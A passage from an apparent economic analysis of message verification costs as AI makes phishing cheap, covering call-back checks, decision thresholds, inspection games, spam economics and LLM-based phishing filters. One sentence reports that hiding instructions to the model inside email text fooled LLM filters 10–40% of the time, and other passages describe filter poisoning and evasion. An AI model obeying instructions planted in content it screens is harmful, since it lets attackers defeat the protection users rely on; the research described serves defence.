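Training may even do harm. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 test campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest people become bolder when a mistake has no consequences. The university didn't choose at random who saw the lessons, so the estimate depends on statistical adjustments for the kind of people who click.

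*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, with the share of staff who fell for test emails dropping from 8.5% to about 4.2% over a year of continuous training. But the share can also drop because the emails get easier, and the hospital's results show how much that could matter. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a 2024 Leiden University review of 69 studies, which found that training improved knowledge and attitudes but barely changed behaviour. A small benefit seems the best estimate for training as most organisations now run it.

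Careful readers can still protect their colleagues. In Rozema and Davis, 17 test emails drew both clicks and reports, and nine of these were reported before anyone clicked. The median time to report was 21 minutes. If the security team can remove an email from every inbox that quickly, one person's check may be worth far more than the protection it gives that person.

### Checks that do not depend on the writing

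When the clerk calls the supplier on a number from the firm's own records, the quality of the email makes no difference. The thief would need to control the supplier's telephone or the person who answers it, and a better language model doesn't help with either. The call still costs $3.33, but it will catch about as many thieves next year as it does now, while a check that relies on reading the email may catch fewer.

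Many other messages allow a check of this kind. An employee who gets an odd request from the boss can walk down the corridor and ask, and an employer can contact a referee through the switchboard of the applicant's old company. Reading can still rule out crude messages in a second or two. For a well-written message, the recipient needs evidence from somewhere the sender doesn't control, which is also why call-backs are a common safeguard on payments.

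### Whether checking becomes the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They claim that as software makes production cheap, the main limit on growth will be people's capacity to verify what it produces. In their model, more computing power and knowledge reduce the cost of automating a task. Verification depends on human time:

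cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the true outcome. Experience shortens the time a check takes but also raises the wage. If a clerk paid $40 an hour takes five minutes to check bank details, each check costs $3.33. If a senior accountant paid $100 an hour does it in half the time, each check costs $4.17.

The formula is hard to apply to the scaffolding email. If nobody checked the email, the firm would discover the fraud when the real supplier asked for its money, perhaps 160 working hours later. Using the clerk's hourly cost, and with experience set to one, the formula gives a verification cost of $6,400, yet a telephone call settles the matter for $3.33. Catalini and colleagues use the long wait to represent the risk that a verifier carries. That risk is reasonable to measure, but a recipient can often avoid the wait by asking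 somebody who already knows the answer.

Their definition of verification also excludes some of the evidence against the claim. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once people can turn it into a measurement, such as a test that a computer program either passes or fails. Heiding and colleagues found that a language model classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false alarms. In ordinary language that is cheap verification, but under Catalini and colleagues' definition it might count as execution. They do warn that software used to check other software can share its blind spots.

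Cheaper production hardly changes the gap between what a single message costs to produce and what it costs to check. If the scaffolding email cost nothing to produce instead of three cents, the gap would grow from $3.30 to $3.33. The number of messages matters much more, because a payments desk with time for 20 checks a day falls behind when 40 requests arrive.

The claim is therefore most convincing where a check needs a particular person's time and the volume is rising. It is weaker where the two sides can agree in advance on proof that software can read, and Catalini and colleagues themselves expect such proof to become more valuable. Their model's prediction depends on the assumption that human checking can't speed up as production does. *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare* (Luberisse, 2025) proposes a similar-sounding ratio, but it compares the cost of checking for two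 groups of people, not the cost of making a message with the cost of checking it.

### Common mistakes in the estimate

For many messages, the largest cost is the time they take up, which firms leave out if they count only losses. Herley describes a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% reached an inbox and took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000. Similarly, a firm's accounts will show a $12,000 payment to a thief but not the hours staff spent on checks or the delays in paying honest suppliers.

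The fiftieth check of the day may be less accurate than the first. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 items, and people increasingly answered "fake". This suggests that tired checkers may raise more false alarms as well as miss things. But the 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgements in total, so at most 42 people can have judged more than 30 items. Hydari and colleagues also cite research in which multitasking severely impaired people's ability to spot phishing. Ho and colleagues found no sign that staff grew tired of training, but most of those lessons lasted only seconds, so the finding doesn't show whether long periods of checking tire people. A firm can look for fatigue by comparing mistakes early and late in a shift.

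People also tend to value private time at zero, whether it is an evening spent finding out if a text message really came from their bank or the hours volunteers spend maintaining free software. Firms can take advantage of this without meaning to. Suppose the building firm saves the clerk's five minutes by making each supplier fill in a form that takes 20 minutes. The firm saves $3.33 per request and the supplier loses $13.33 at the same hourly rate, but the firm's accounts include only the saving.

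## Deciding which messages are worth checking

A recipient can trust a message and act on it, check it first, or ignore it. If the check is perfect, the recipient acts on every genuine message and on no harmful ones. The average results are then:

| Choice | Average result per message |
|---|---|
| Trust | (1 − q)B − qL |
| Check | (1 − q)B − s |
| Ignore | 0 |

Trusting and checking earn the same from genuine messages, so the choice between them depends on what the harmful ones cost. A check costs s every time, while trusting costs L in a fraction q of cases. Checking is therefore better than trusting when

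q > s/L

Checking is better than ignoring when the genuine messages earn more than the checks cost. That requires (1 − q)B to be greater than s, which means

q < 1 − s/B

Recipients should trust the kinds of message that are rarely harmful, ignore the kinds that nearly always are, and check those in between. If s is greater than BL/(B + L), checking is not worthwhile at any value of q, so recipients should trust messages when q is below B/(B + L) and ignore them otherwise.

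Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the risks and benefits of the test and the treatment. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. Zhou, Yao and Luo applied the same idea to spam. Their filter accepts an email, rejects it, or leaves it undecided until somebody gathers more information.

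### A thousand messages a week

Suppose the building firm's accounts office gets 1,000 messages a week asking it to pay an invoice, correct an order or update a supplier's details. Of these, 990 are genuine and worth $20 each to the firm. The other ten are harmful, and trusting one costs the firm $5,000 on average, less than Friday's $12,000 because many invoices are smaller. Each check costs $3.33 for the clerk's time on the telephone.

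| Policy | Gained from genuine messages | Lost to harmful messages | Cost of checks | Weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust all | $19,800 | $50,000 | $0 | −$30,200 |
| Check all | $19,800 | $0 | $3,333 | $16,467 |
| Ignore all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With these numbers, checking is the best choice whenever the harmful share, q, is between one in 1,500 and five in six. The office's actual share is one in 100, but a manager who guessed one in 1,000 or one in ten would make the same decision, so a rough estimate of q is often good enough. The estimate of the cost per check, s, doesn't have to be exact either. Checking everything still gains $13,967 at $5.83 a check, the figure that includes interruptions and false alarms.

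The office can do better by checking only some kinds of request. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 messages ask for a change to bank details, and nine of these are harmful, with an average loss of $5,500. The other 940 include one harmful message, which would cost $500. Checking only the 60 costs $200 and leaves the office with the $500 loss, for a weekly result of $19,100. Checking the other 940 as well would cost $3,133 to save $500.

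Harm is rare among those 940 messages, but checking them all would still be worthwhile if the one harmful message would cost $5,000. At that loss, checking breaks even when one message in 1,500 is harmful, and here the rate is one in 940.

### What it costs to swamp the office

Suppose somebody sends the office many more harmful messages. Each one costs $3.33 to check and earns the firm nothing. The genuine messages bring in $19,800 a week, which pays for 5,940 checks. The 990 genuine messages use 990 of those checks, so the gain from checking everything falls to zero when there are 4,950 harmful messages.

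At three cents each, these messages cost their sender about $149. The firm is $16,467 a week worse off than before, even though it catches every fraud. If more harmful messages arrive, the firm does better to ignore every message, including the 990 genuine requests.

A thief gains nothing from this if the checks are perfect, though it would suit a vandal, a business rival or someone demanding money to stop. But if clerks miss one harmful message in a hundred, each harmful message sent costs the firm an average of $50 in fraud on top of the $3.33. About 309 harmful messages, which cost about $9 to send, are then enough to cancel the gain. Three would probably get through, earning the thief thousands of dollars.

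The firm would run out of staff time well before it received 4,950 harmful messages. Checking 5,940 messages at five minutes each takes 495 hours, more than twelve clerks can work in a 40-hour week. Two clerks can check 960 messages in that time, slightly fewer than the original 1,000.

If the number of harmful messages rises to 990, half of all incoming messages are harmful. The two clerks, picking messages at random, would find about 480 genuine ones, and the weekly result would fall from about $15,800 to $6,400. With enough clerks to check every message, the result would be $13,200. Sending the 990 messages costs about $30.

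When staff time is limited like this, the clerk's wage understates the cost of a check. An hour spent checking twelve messages from the original mix brings in about $238 from the genuine ones. Until the firm can hire someone, each hour a clerk spends on something less useful costs it that $238, not just the $40 wage.

### When senders respond to checks

The analysis so far treats the harmful share of messages as fixed, but thieves can respond to what the firm does. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called the mistake of ignoring such responses the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

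Tsebelis's example was speeding. If the police are always on the road, drivers slow down, and the police then have no reason to be there. Once they leave, drivers speed up again. The same can happen with a payments desk. If the firm checks everything, thieves go elsewhere, and the firm would then save money by not checking. Neither side can settle on always doing one thing. In equilibrium, each acts only some of the time, at a rate that gives the other no reason to change, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

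Suppose the firm checks a share x of messages. A thief whose message escapes a check earns G − c. One whose message the firm checks loses c and also pays b, which might be a fine or a bond, meaning money staked on the message that the recipient can keep. The thief breaks even when (1 − x)G − xb = c, so the check rate needed to deter thieves is

x = (G − c)/(G + b)

The firm, for its part, has no preference between checking and trusting when the harmful share is

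q = s/L

Each side's rate depends on the other side's costs and gains. If the firm halves the cost of a check, the harmful share falls from one in 1,500 to one in 3,000, and the check rate stays the same. A bigger penalty lets the firm check less often but leaves the harmful share unchanged, because the firm reduces its checks until cheating is worthwhile again.

Penalties can greatly reduce the amount of checking a firm needs to do. Suppose a thief keeps half of the $5,000, so G is $2,500. With no penalty, the firm has to check all but one message in about 83,000 to remove the profit. If getting caught costs the thief $2,500, the firm needs to check half of them, and at $22,500 only a tenth. These penalties are averages per failed attempt, so a $100,000 fine that reaches one thief in a thousand counts as only $100, and the firm would still have to check 96% of its messages.

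#### Where the game stops fitting

These formulas assume that checks are perfect, that thieves know or learn the check rate, and that each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. They also assume that a thief who expects to lose money stays away. Tsebelis argued that people would reach the same rates without sophisticated reasoning, by switching to whatever had been working better. Such switching can also leave the two rates circling the equilibrium without settling there.

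It is least realistic to assume perfect checks when messages are cheap. If clerks miss one harmful message in a hundred, a thief earns an average of $25 per message even when the firm checks everything, and each message costs three cents to send. To deter that thief, the firm would need to add a penalty of about $25 per failed attempt. Without one, something else has to limit the number of frauds, such as a shortage of money mules. This may be why an office would see one harmful message in 100, which is 15 times the equilibrium rate.

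Announcing the check rate also changes the result. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analysed inspectors who can publicly commit to checking at random, for instance with a device whose odds the other side can verify. The inspector chooses the same rate as before, but the other side now obeys the rules, because otherwise the inspector could raise the rate very slightly so that cheating loses on average.

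With a $2,500 penalty, the firm would commit to checking half its messages, or slightly more. Its average cost per message would be $1.67, compared with $3.33 when it can't commit. With no penalty, it would have to commit to checking nearly every message, so announcing the commitment would save almost nothing. The commitment also has to be credible, since a firm that sees no fraud for a year will be tempted to stop checking.

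Thieves can also exploit a limited supply of checks. In von Stengel's model, the thief can keep count of the inspections and cheat without risk once none are left. Suppose an inspector has one check to use over two days, and a thief loses as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding. The inspector should use the check on the first day with probability one third. Always using it then would leave the second day unprotected. A payments desk that usually finishes its checks by Thursday is likewise unprotected on Friday.

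#### What people did in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested how penalties affected 196 people, who made 5,880 decisions in total. Some participants could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft earned five points, and the punishment for getting caught was either six or 25 points. An inspection cost five points and earned ten if it uncovered a theft.

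The model predicts that people steal half the time at either level of punishment, and that the inspection rate falls from 83% to 20% when the punishment rises. Inspections fell, but by less than predicted, and theft also fell instead of staying the same. Rauhut and Junker think people could only partly work out what their opponents would do.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, then strengthened the inspectors' incentives in an experiment with 200 people. This is the closest test of what happens when checking gets cheaper. Theft fell, as the model predicts, but inspectors also inspected more often, which it doesn't predict. The participants played for small sums and knew the rules in advance. Still, people cheated less when inspectors had more reason to check, which is the prediction that matters most to a payments desk.

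### When messages compete for attention

Inspection games are about dishonest senders, but honest ones can cause congestion too. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, modelled this with advertisers and a reader who opens some of the messages at random. A sender joins in only if the expected profit covers the cost of sending. The last sender to join just breaks even:

share of messages examined × profit if examined = sending cost

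The reader keeps opening messages until the effort of opening one more equals the average value of a message. How many the reader opens therefore depends on the quality of what senders send, and senders respond to that number.

To see what happens when sending gets ten times cheaper, suppose 10,000 senders could each write to the same purchasing department. The most eager sender would earn $10 if staff examined the message, and this profit falls steadily to zero for the least eager. The value of a message to the department falls in the same way, from $8 to zero. Each additional message is harder to examine, so the hundredth costs 60 cents of effort and the thousandth $6. These numbers are made up, but the results follow from Anderson and de Palma's conditions.

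| | Sending costs $1 | Sending costs 10 cents, same number examined | Sending costs 10 cents, department adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 5,000 | 9,091 | 8,817 |
| Messages examined | 1,000 | 1,000 | 746 |
| Share examined | 20% | 11% | 8.5% |
| Average value of an examined message | $6.00 | $4.36 | $4.47 |
| Department's gain after effort | $3,000 | $1,364 | $1,667 |

When the price of sending a message falls tenfold, the number of messages rises less than tenfold, because each one is less likely to be read as more people write. The extra messages come from senders with less to offer. The department responds by reading about a quarter fewer messages, which makes things worse for senders with something useful to say. Even though no sender lies, the department's gain falls by 44%.

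Cheaper sending can help a recipient who has time to read every message and would gladly read more, because it brings in useful messages that nobody would otherwise have sent. Anderson and de Palma found that a small subsidy for senders helps in that case, while a small charge helps when messages are already going unread. A recipient should therefore find out whether messages are going unread before trying to discourage senders.

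The outcome is worst when the messages that pay senders best are the least useful to readers. Anderson and de Palma compare this to Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good. Suppose plenty of people have a worthless offer that earns them $2.50 each time somebody examines it. At three cents a message, they'll keep sending until readers examine only 1.2% of the mail. An honest sender who would earn $1 from an examined message can then expect only 1.2 cents from each three-cent message, and stops sending. Once readers realise that the remaining offers are worthless, they may stop opening anything.

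The model leaves out some things that matter here. Each sender writes only once, whereas software makes it easy to send ten versions. Readers can always drop an offer after examining it, so no message can do harm, and the model describes congestion but not deception. Readers also choose messages at random, though Anderson and de Palma considered readers who first throw out the obviously uninteresting ones, and found that congestion worked in much the same way among the rest. Tailoring would make that first sort less useful, since more messages would pass it.

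### When cheaper checking leaves people worse off

Halving the cost of checks saves the accounts office $1,667 a week, even if thieves don't react. But cheaper checks may not benefit every recipient, because some senders provide useful information as well as trying to persuade, and they may provide less of it when recipients can check for themselves.

*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender who pays for public evidence, such as a product test, hoping that recipients will accept an offer. Recipients see the result and can then pay to learn the truth. Under certain conditions, cheaper checking leads the sender to stop providing evidence. Recipients then check more often but end up knowing less.

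The following case meets the conditions. A new product has a 20% chance of being good. Buying a bad one, or passing up a good one, costs a buyer $100. The cost of a check varies across buyers, spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The firm chooses the test that earns it the most after paying for the test.

| | Checks cost up to $83 | Checks cost up to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's public test | Passes every good product and a quarter of bad ones | None |
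| Chance that a buyer checks | 24% | 40% |
| Chance that a buyer decides wrongly | 8% | 12% |
| Average spending on checks | $6 | $4 |
| Average total cost to a buyer | $14 | $16 |

When checks are expensive, the test is useful to everybody. Buyers who see a fail know that the product is bad and don't need to check. For those who see a pass, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and 60% of them check. The rest buy without checking, so the firm sells to 28% of all buyers on average. The test costs the firm as much as it earns from about 15% of all buyers.

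Once no check costs more than $50, every buyer who sees a passing result would check, and sales with the test would drop to an average of 20% of buyers. After paying for the test, the firm would keep the equivalent of sales to 5%. Without the test it sells to 8%, because some buyers check on their own and find that the product is good, so the firm drops the test. Buyers then spend less on checks but make more mistakes, and the firm earns less than it did when checks were expensive.

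This harmful result depends on the sender having to pay for evidence. Lukyanov and Safaryan discuss a model by Matysková and Montes in which evidence costs the sender nothing directly. In that model's comparable case, with two possible states and two choices, cheaper checking never hurts the recipient. They also cite Yang (2026), where cheaper checking makes correct decisions at least as likely under one set of assumptions. Cheaper checking can therefore hurt the recipient, but it does not always do so.

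Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Their sender is a platform that earns more when customers choose a certain product, whether or not it suits them. Customers can check a recommendation, but some find this harder than others. The platform sets its standards in advance and sticks to them.

In one example, half of all products are bad, and checking is 20 times as hard on average for 30% of customers as for the other 70%. While checking is fairly hard overall, the platform recommends 39% of the bad products, because a lower standard would prompt too many of the more able customers to check. Once checking becomes easy enough, these customers check whatever the platform does, so it gains little by keeping their trust. It then focuses on the customers who still don't check and recommends 92% of the bad products.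 Average customer welfare drops by 6% at that point.

The average does not show which customers are worse off. Customers who can check easily still avoid the bad products, while those who find checking difficult buy many more of them. Even so, Gao and Ma note that customers as a whole approach the best possible outcome if checking becomes almost free for everyone. A partial improvement is dangerous if it mainly helps people who were already careful.

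The effect also disappears if the platform can't commit to a standard and instead decides about each product as it comes along. In that case, cheaper checking never increases false recommendations or lowers customers' welfare. An established shop or rating agency might be able to commit, because it has published rules or a reputation to protect. The thief behind the scaffolding email has neither and wasn't offering useful evidence anyway. The accounts office can therefore make its checks cheaper without worrying about either result. A regulator who plans to make ratings easier to check should consider how the rating agencies will respond.

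### What the cost gap leaves out

The cost gap, s − c, doesn't appear in any of the decision rules here, so neither the sender nor the recipient can use its size to decide what to do.

Suppose the building firm is about to place a $2 million order with a new supplier whose tender might be fake. Software could have written the tender for three cents, and visiting the supplier's yard costs $500. Although checking costs almost $500 more than writing the tender, the visit is worthwhile if the whole sum is at risk and more than one such tender in 4,000 is fraudulent. A newsletter that also cost three cents to send might need a ten-second look, which costs the firm 11 cents. Checking it costs only eight cents more than sending it, but if the newsletter is worth five cents to the firm, the clerk should delete it unread.

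## Filtering messages before anyone reads them

Software can examine messages like that newsletter before the clerk sees them and either deliver them or set them aside, so fewer harmful messages reach the people who would have to check them. Such filters kept email usable after bulk advertisers began using it in the 1990s, partly because most spam earned its senders very little.

### What spam earned

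Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured spammers' sales by infiltrating Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected and were using to send email. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to the senders, and changed the links in the emails. Anyone who clicked on an advertisement for Storm's online pharmacy came to a harmless copy of the site, which showed an error message at the checkout. These are the results for 26 days:

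| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88 (the figure Herley used), or $7.86 per million emails. If the spammers split sales evenly with the pharmacy, they earned $3.93 per million. Criminals who sent spam for hire charged almost $80 per million, about 20 times as much. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the campaign themselves, since a paying customer would have lost money. They thought these thin margins might leave spammers vulnerable to new defences, but warned against applying results from 28 sales to other spam.

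Filters already stopped most of the pharmacy emails that Storm sent. Of those sent to test accounts at Gmail, about one in 14,600 reached the inbox. None did at Hotmail, and a commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760.

Spam cost everybody else far more than it earned. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that American firms and consumers lost almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 lost for every dollar of revenue. A working paper of the same title by Reiley and Rao says this ratio is three times the ratio for car theft. The spam ratio is rough because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) gives the estimate of spammers' takings as $300 million, which would reduce the ratio to about 67.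 The costs include users' time and spending on technology, and Rao and Reiley thought the total would have been much higher if firms had not invested in filters.

### How filters recognise spam

Email was designed with no way to confirm who had sent a message. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), administrators in the 1990s responded to spam with improvised rules, such as blocking certain keywords. They also shared blocklists of the network addresses of computers that had sent spam, which let a mail server refuse a message without examining its text. In the Storm study, 81% of the infected computers that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such list. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest appeared within 90 minutes. Spammers got around blocklists by infecting computers that had no record of sending spam, which is partly why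 networks like Storm existed.

A Bayesian filter learns from messages that people have already sorted. Suppose half of the building firm's past mail was spam, so that a new message starts with odds of one to one. The word "refinance" appeared in 20% of the spam and 0.1% of the genuine mail, which makes it 200 times as common in spam. "Scaffolding" appeared in 0.1% of the spam and 5% of the genuine mail, so it is 50 times as common in genuine mail. For a message that contains both words,

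odds of spam = 1 × 200 × 1/50 = 4

which is a probability of 80%. The calculation treats each word as separate evidence, although words that usually appear together partly repeat the same evidence.

Spammers tried to skew these statistics by adding innocent words. If the message also contains "invoice", and that word is ten times as common in the firm's genuine mail as in spam, the odds that it is spam fall to 0.4 and the probability to 29%. But outsiders found it hard to guess which words would work. When John Graham-Cumming added random words to spam in 2004, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He found effective words by sending one user 10,000 messages with hidden images that showed him which ones got through. Email programs can prevent this by not loading images. A year later, Lowd and Meek showed that words typical of genuine mail could get spam through, but that retraining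 the filter on newer messages fixed the problem.

Poisoning can also make a filter flag genuine mail. When Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam, the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

Large email providers can pool their users' spam reports. Van Allen (2015) describes how Gmail's filter learns from people who click "Report spam". Suppose a spammer sends a million similar emails and the provider needs 100 reports to recognise them. At five seconds a report, users spend about eight minutes in total. If a million people each took one second to delete the email, they would lose 278 hours. Someone who filters only their own mail cannot learn from other people's reports and bears the whole cost of the filter. Reiley and Rao argue that these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few providers.

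Providers also track how recipients react to each sender. Google advises bulk senders to keep their complaint rate below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%, according to Leave Me Alone, a company that sells tools for clearing inboxes. A shop that emails 5,000 customers reaches the lower limit with five complaints and the upper one with 15.

### What tailoring takes away

Most of these methods depend on repetition. A blocklist works against computers that have sent spam before, and a user's report protects other people only if they receive something similar. A complaint rate means little for an address that has written to 20 people. Tailored messages have little text in common, and a sender can spread them over many addresses. Tailoring also has the same effect as poisoning, but the sender does not have to guess which words the filter will accept, since the scaffolding email consists almost entirely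 of words from the clerk's ordinary mail.

When Heiding and colleagues were preparing their experiment, mail programs blocked the ordinary phishing emails they had taken from their own inboxes, often because people had already reported the text or the links. The researchers rewrote one of these until every program they tested accepted it, and they sent their emails in batches of ten to avoid filters. They assumed that a phisher would need a new web domain, at about $1, for every 100 emails to escape a bad reputation, which would cost about one cent per email.

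Older filters also do worse when software rewrites the text. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites work by Pajola and colleagues in which filters trained on old datasets lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on software-written emails. It also cites Afane and colleagues, who found that Gmail's filter and two other widely used products were substantially less effective against reworded phishing emails.

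A large provider can still see patterns that a single firm can't. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That averages 1.6 people per organisation, too few for most organisations to notice anything, but Microsoft could see the whole campaign.

Most payment fraud by email still opens with a generic message. SC Media reports about 10.7 million attempts in the first quarter of 2026 to trick staff into making payments or sending sensitive documents. Between 82% and 84% of these emails were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" But such a short message gives a filter very little to examine, and the sender can tailor the next one after the recipient replies.

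### Filters that use language models

A language model can assess the request in a message, even if nobody has sent the same words before. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails from online databases, and it caught only 81% of that group. It caught every email that software or human experts had written for the study, and it often mentioned the sender's address in its explanations. However, 250 of those emails came from one set of instructions and targeted invented people, so they may have been unusually alike.

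Eighteen genuine emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would still have about a 5% chance (0.85 to the 18th power) of flagging none of the 18, so by the usual statistical standard the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Ruling out even a 1% rate would take about 300 genuine emails with none flagged.

Later tests did find false alarms. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of genuine emails in English, GPT-4o 10% and Grok-3 24%. Detection rates were 89% to 100%, but these are very uncertain because the published percentages imply about 170 genuine emails and only nine phishing ones. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 25% of genuine emails in Hindi and 31% in Bangla, which would be a serious problem for a firm with suppliers who write in those languages. Attacks that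 reworded the emails, switched language or hid instructions to the model in the text succeeded 10% to 40% of the time.

Toth and colleagues tested models on 23,100 emails: 3,300 real ones and six software rewrites of each. Gemini-3.1-Pro accepted only 33 phishing emails as genuine but labelled 398 genuine emails as phishing. When the researchers also gave it the sender, links and attachment names, these numbers fell to 13 and 215. If a third of the emails were genuine, the share of genuine emails labelled as phishing fell from about 5% to 3%. Without those details, Qwen-2.5-72B labelled just 29 genuine emails as phishing but accepted 1,190 phishing emails as genuine.

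The labels in such tests are also sometimes wrong. One email that a public dataset listed as phishing was a real enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Gemini correctly classified it as genuine once it had the extra details, but the test counted this as an error.

Some filters examine the page behind a link. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), two commercial models caught 94% and 90% of phishing websites and wrongly flagged 2.9% and 6.2% of harmless ones. These filters wouldn't help with the scaffolding email, which has no link.

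Large providers report much better results for their whole systems. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* says that a new language model, one of several changes to Gmail in 2024, blocked 20% more spam than before. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, so a failure rate of 0.1% would let through about 14 million daily. Bulk spam presumably makes up most of the total, so the average is weak evidence of how well Gmail blocks tailored messages.

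### Why most flagged messages can be genuine

Like human readers, even an accurate filter flags mostly genuine messages when harmful ones are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 97% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. Out of 100,000 messages:

| | Harmful | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 999 | 1,096 |
| Delivered | 3 | 98,901 | 98,904 |
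| All messages | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged messages are harmful. Catching all 100 harmful messages would hardly change that share, but reducing false alarms to 0.05% of harmless messages would raise it to 66%. According to Van Allen, Google claimed in 2015 that Gmail misfiled less than 0.05% of wanted mail.

Buyers should be wary of results from tests in which half the messages are harmful. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) reports on a filter in commercial use. It caught 9,128 of 10,000 messages that carriers had flagged as spam, but also flagged 2,652 of 10,000 that they had delivered. In that test, 77% of the messages the filter flagged were spam. With the same error rates and one harmful message in 1,000, only about 0.3% of the messages it flagged would be harmful. Some of the delivered messages may have been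 spam that the carriers missed, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower.

The share of a filter's alarms that are false also depends on whether another filter has already screened the mail. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft (2025) reports screening an average of 5 billion emails a day. These figures suggest that roughly one incoming email in 54 is phishing. At that rate, 65% of the messages flagged by the 97% filter would be harmful. If a firm puts a second filter behind its provider's, far fewer harmful messages will reach the second filter, so a larger share of its alarms will be false.

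### The accounts office with a filter

Ten of the 1,000 messages that reach the accounts office each week are harmful, and nine of those are among the 60 requests to change bank details. Suppose the firm adds a filter that wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages. The table compares the weekly results if the filter catches 97% of harmful messages and if it catches 80%. It leaves out the price of the filter.

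| Policy | Filter catches 97% | Filter catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, call about everything | $16,467 | $16,467 |
| No filter, call about bank changes only | $19,100 | $19,100 |
| Discard flagged messages, trust the rest | $18,102 | $9,602 |
| Call about flagged messages, trust the rest | $18,235 | $9,740 |
| Call about all bank changes and any other flagged message | $19,550 | $19,466 |

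The office does better using the better filter than calling about everything, and better still calling about every bank change without a filter. Adding the filter to those calls gains the office another $450 a week, and it loses little if the filter turns out to be worse than promised. If the clerk called only about the bank changes that the filter flagged, the firm would save $169 a week in calls but lose an average of $1,485 to the frauds the filter missed.

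The filter also raises the sender's costs. If it blocks 97% of tailored emails, each one that arrives has cost its sender $1 instead of three cents. An unfiltered email brings in about 32 cents, based on the university's 10% click rate and Heiding and colleagues' figures for what a click earns. The filter would cut that income to one cent per email sent, which is less than the three cents the email costs. The thief who stands to gain $6,000 from Friday's invoice would still profit if more than one delivered email in 6,000 worked. Filters can therefore drive out people who steal small sums from many victims without deterring someone after a large payment. A careful thief could also try out drafts on a test account, as Heiding and colleagues did, and send only those that got through.

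### Lost mail and other channels

Recipients seldom find out about a filter's false alarms, because they don't know anyone wrote to them. If UC San Diego Health's filter matched the 0.05% false-alarm rate that Google claimed for Gmail, it would misfile about 7,500 of the hospital's roughly 15 million genuine emails each month. A spam folder lets people recover these messages, but only if they spend time looking through it.

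These mistakes probably fall most heavily on strangers, who have no history with the recipient. Suppose 2% of wanted mail is first contact and all the errors fall on it. An overall error rate of 0.05% would then mean that one in 40 wanted messages from strangers is misfiled. Organisations that write to many people also worry about being misfiled, and Google's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* mentions questions from retailers, nonprofits and political groups.

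Senders can also move to channels with weaker filters. OffSeq's *Email threat landscape*, a summary of Microsoft's findings, reports that malicious call attempts on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service, were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level in the second quarter of 2026. Phishing emails fell from 8.3 billion in the first quarter to 7.6 billion in the second. This looks like senders switching from email to calls, but the closure of Tycoon2FA, a service that sold phishing tools to criminals, may explain some of the fall. Email phishing also recovered to nearly 3 billion in September, according to a later OffSeq summary, so at least some of the calls may have added to email phishing rather than replaced it.

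Filters for text messages involve similar trade-offs. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a combination of filters that kept false alarms low missed 7.31% of spam texts, while another that coped better with disguised spam flagged more genuine messages. An email filter can't stop a thief who phones the clerk and pretends to be the scaffolding supplier, but the clerk's usual call to the supplier would still catch the thief.

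## Making the origin of a message easy to verify

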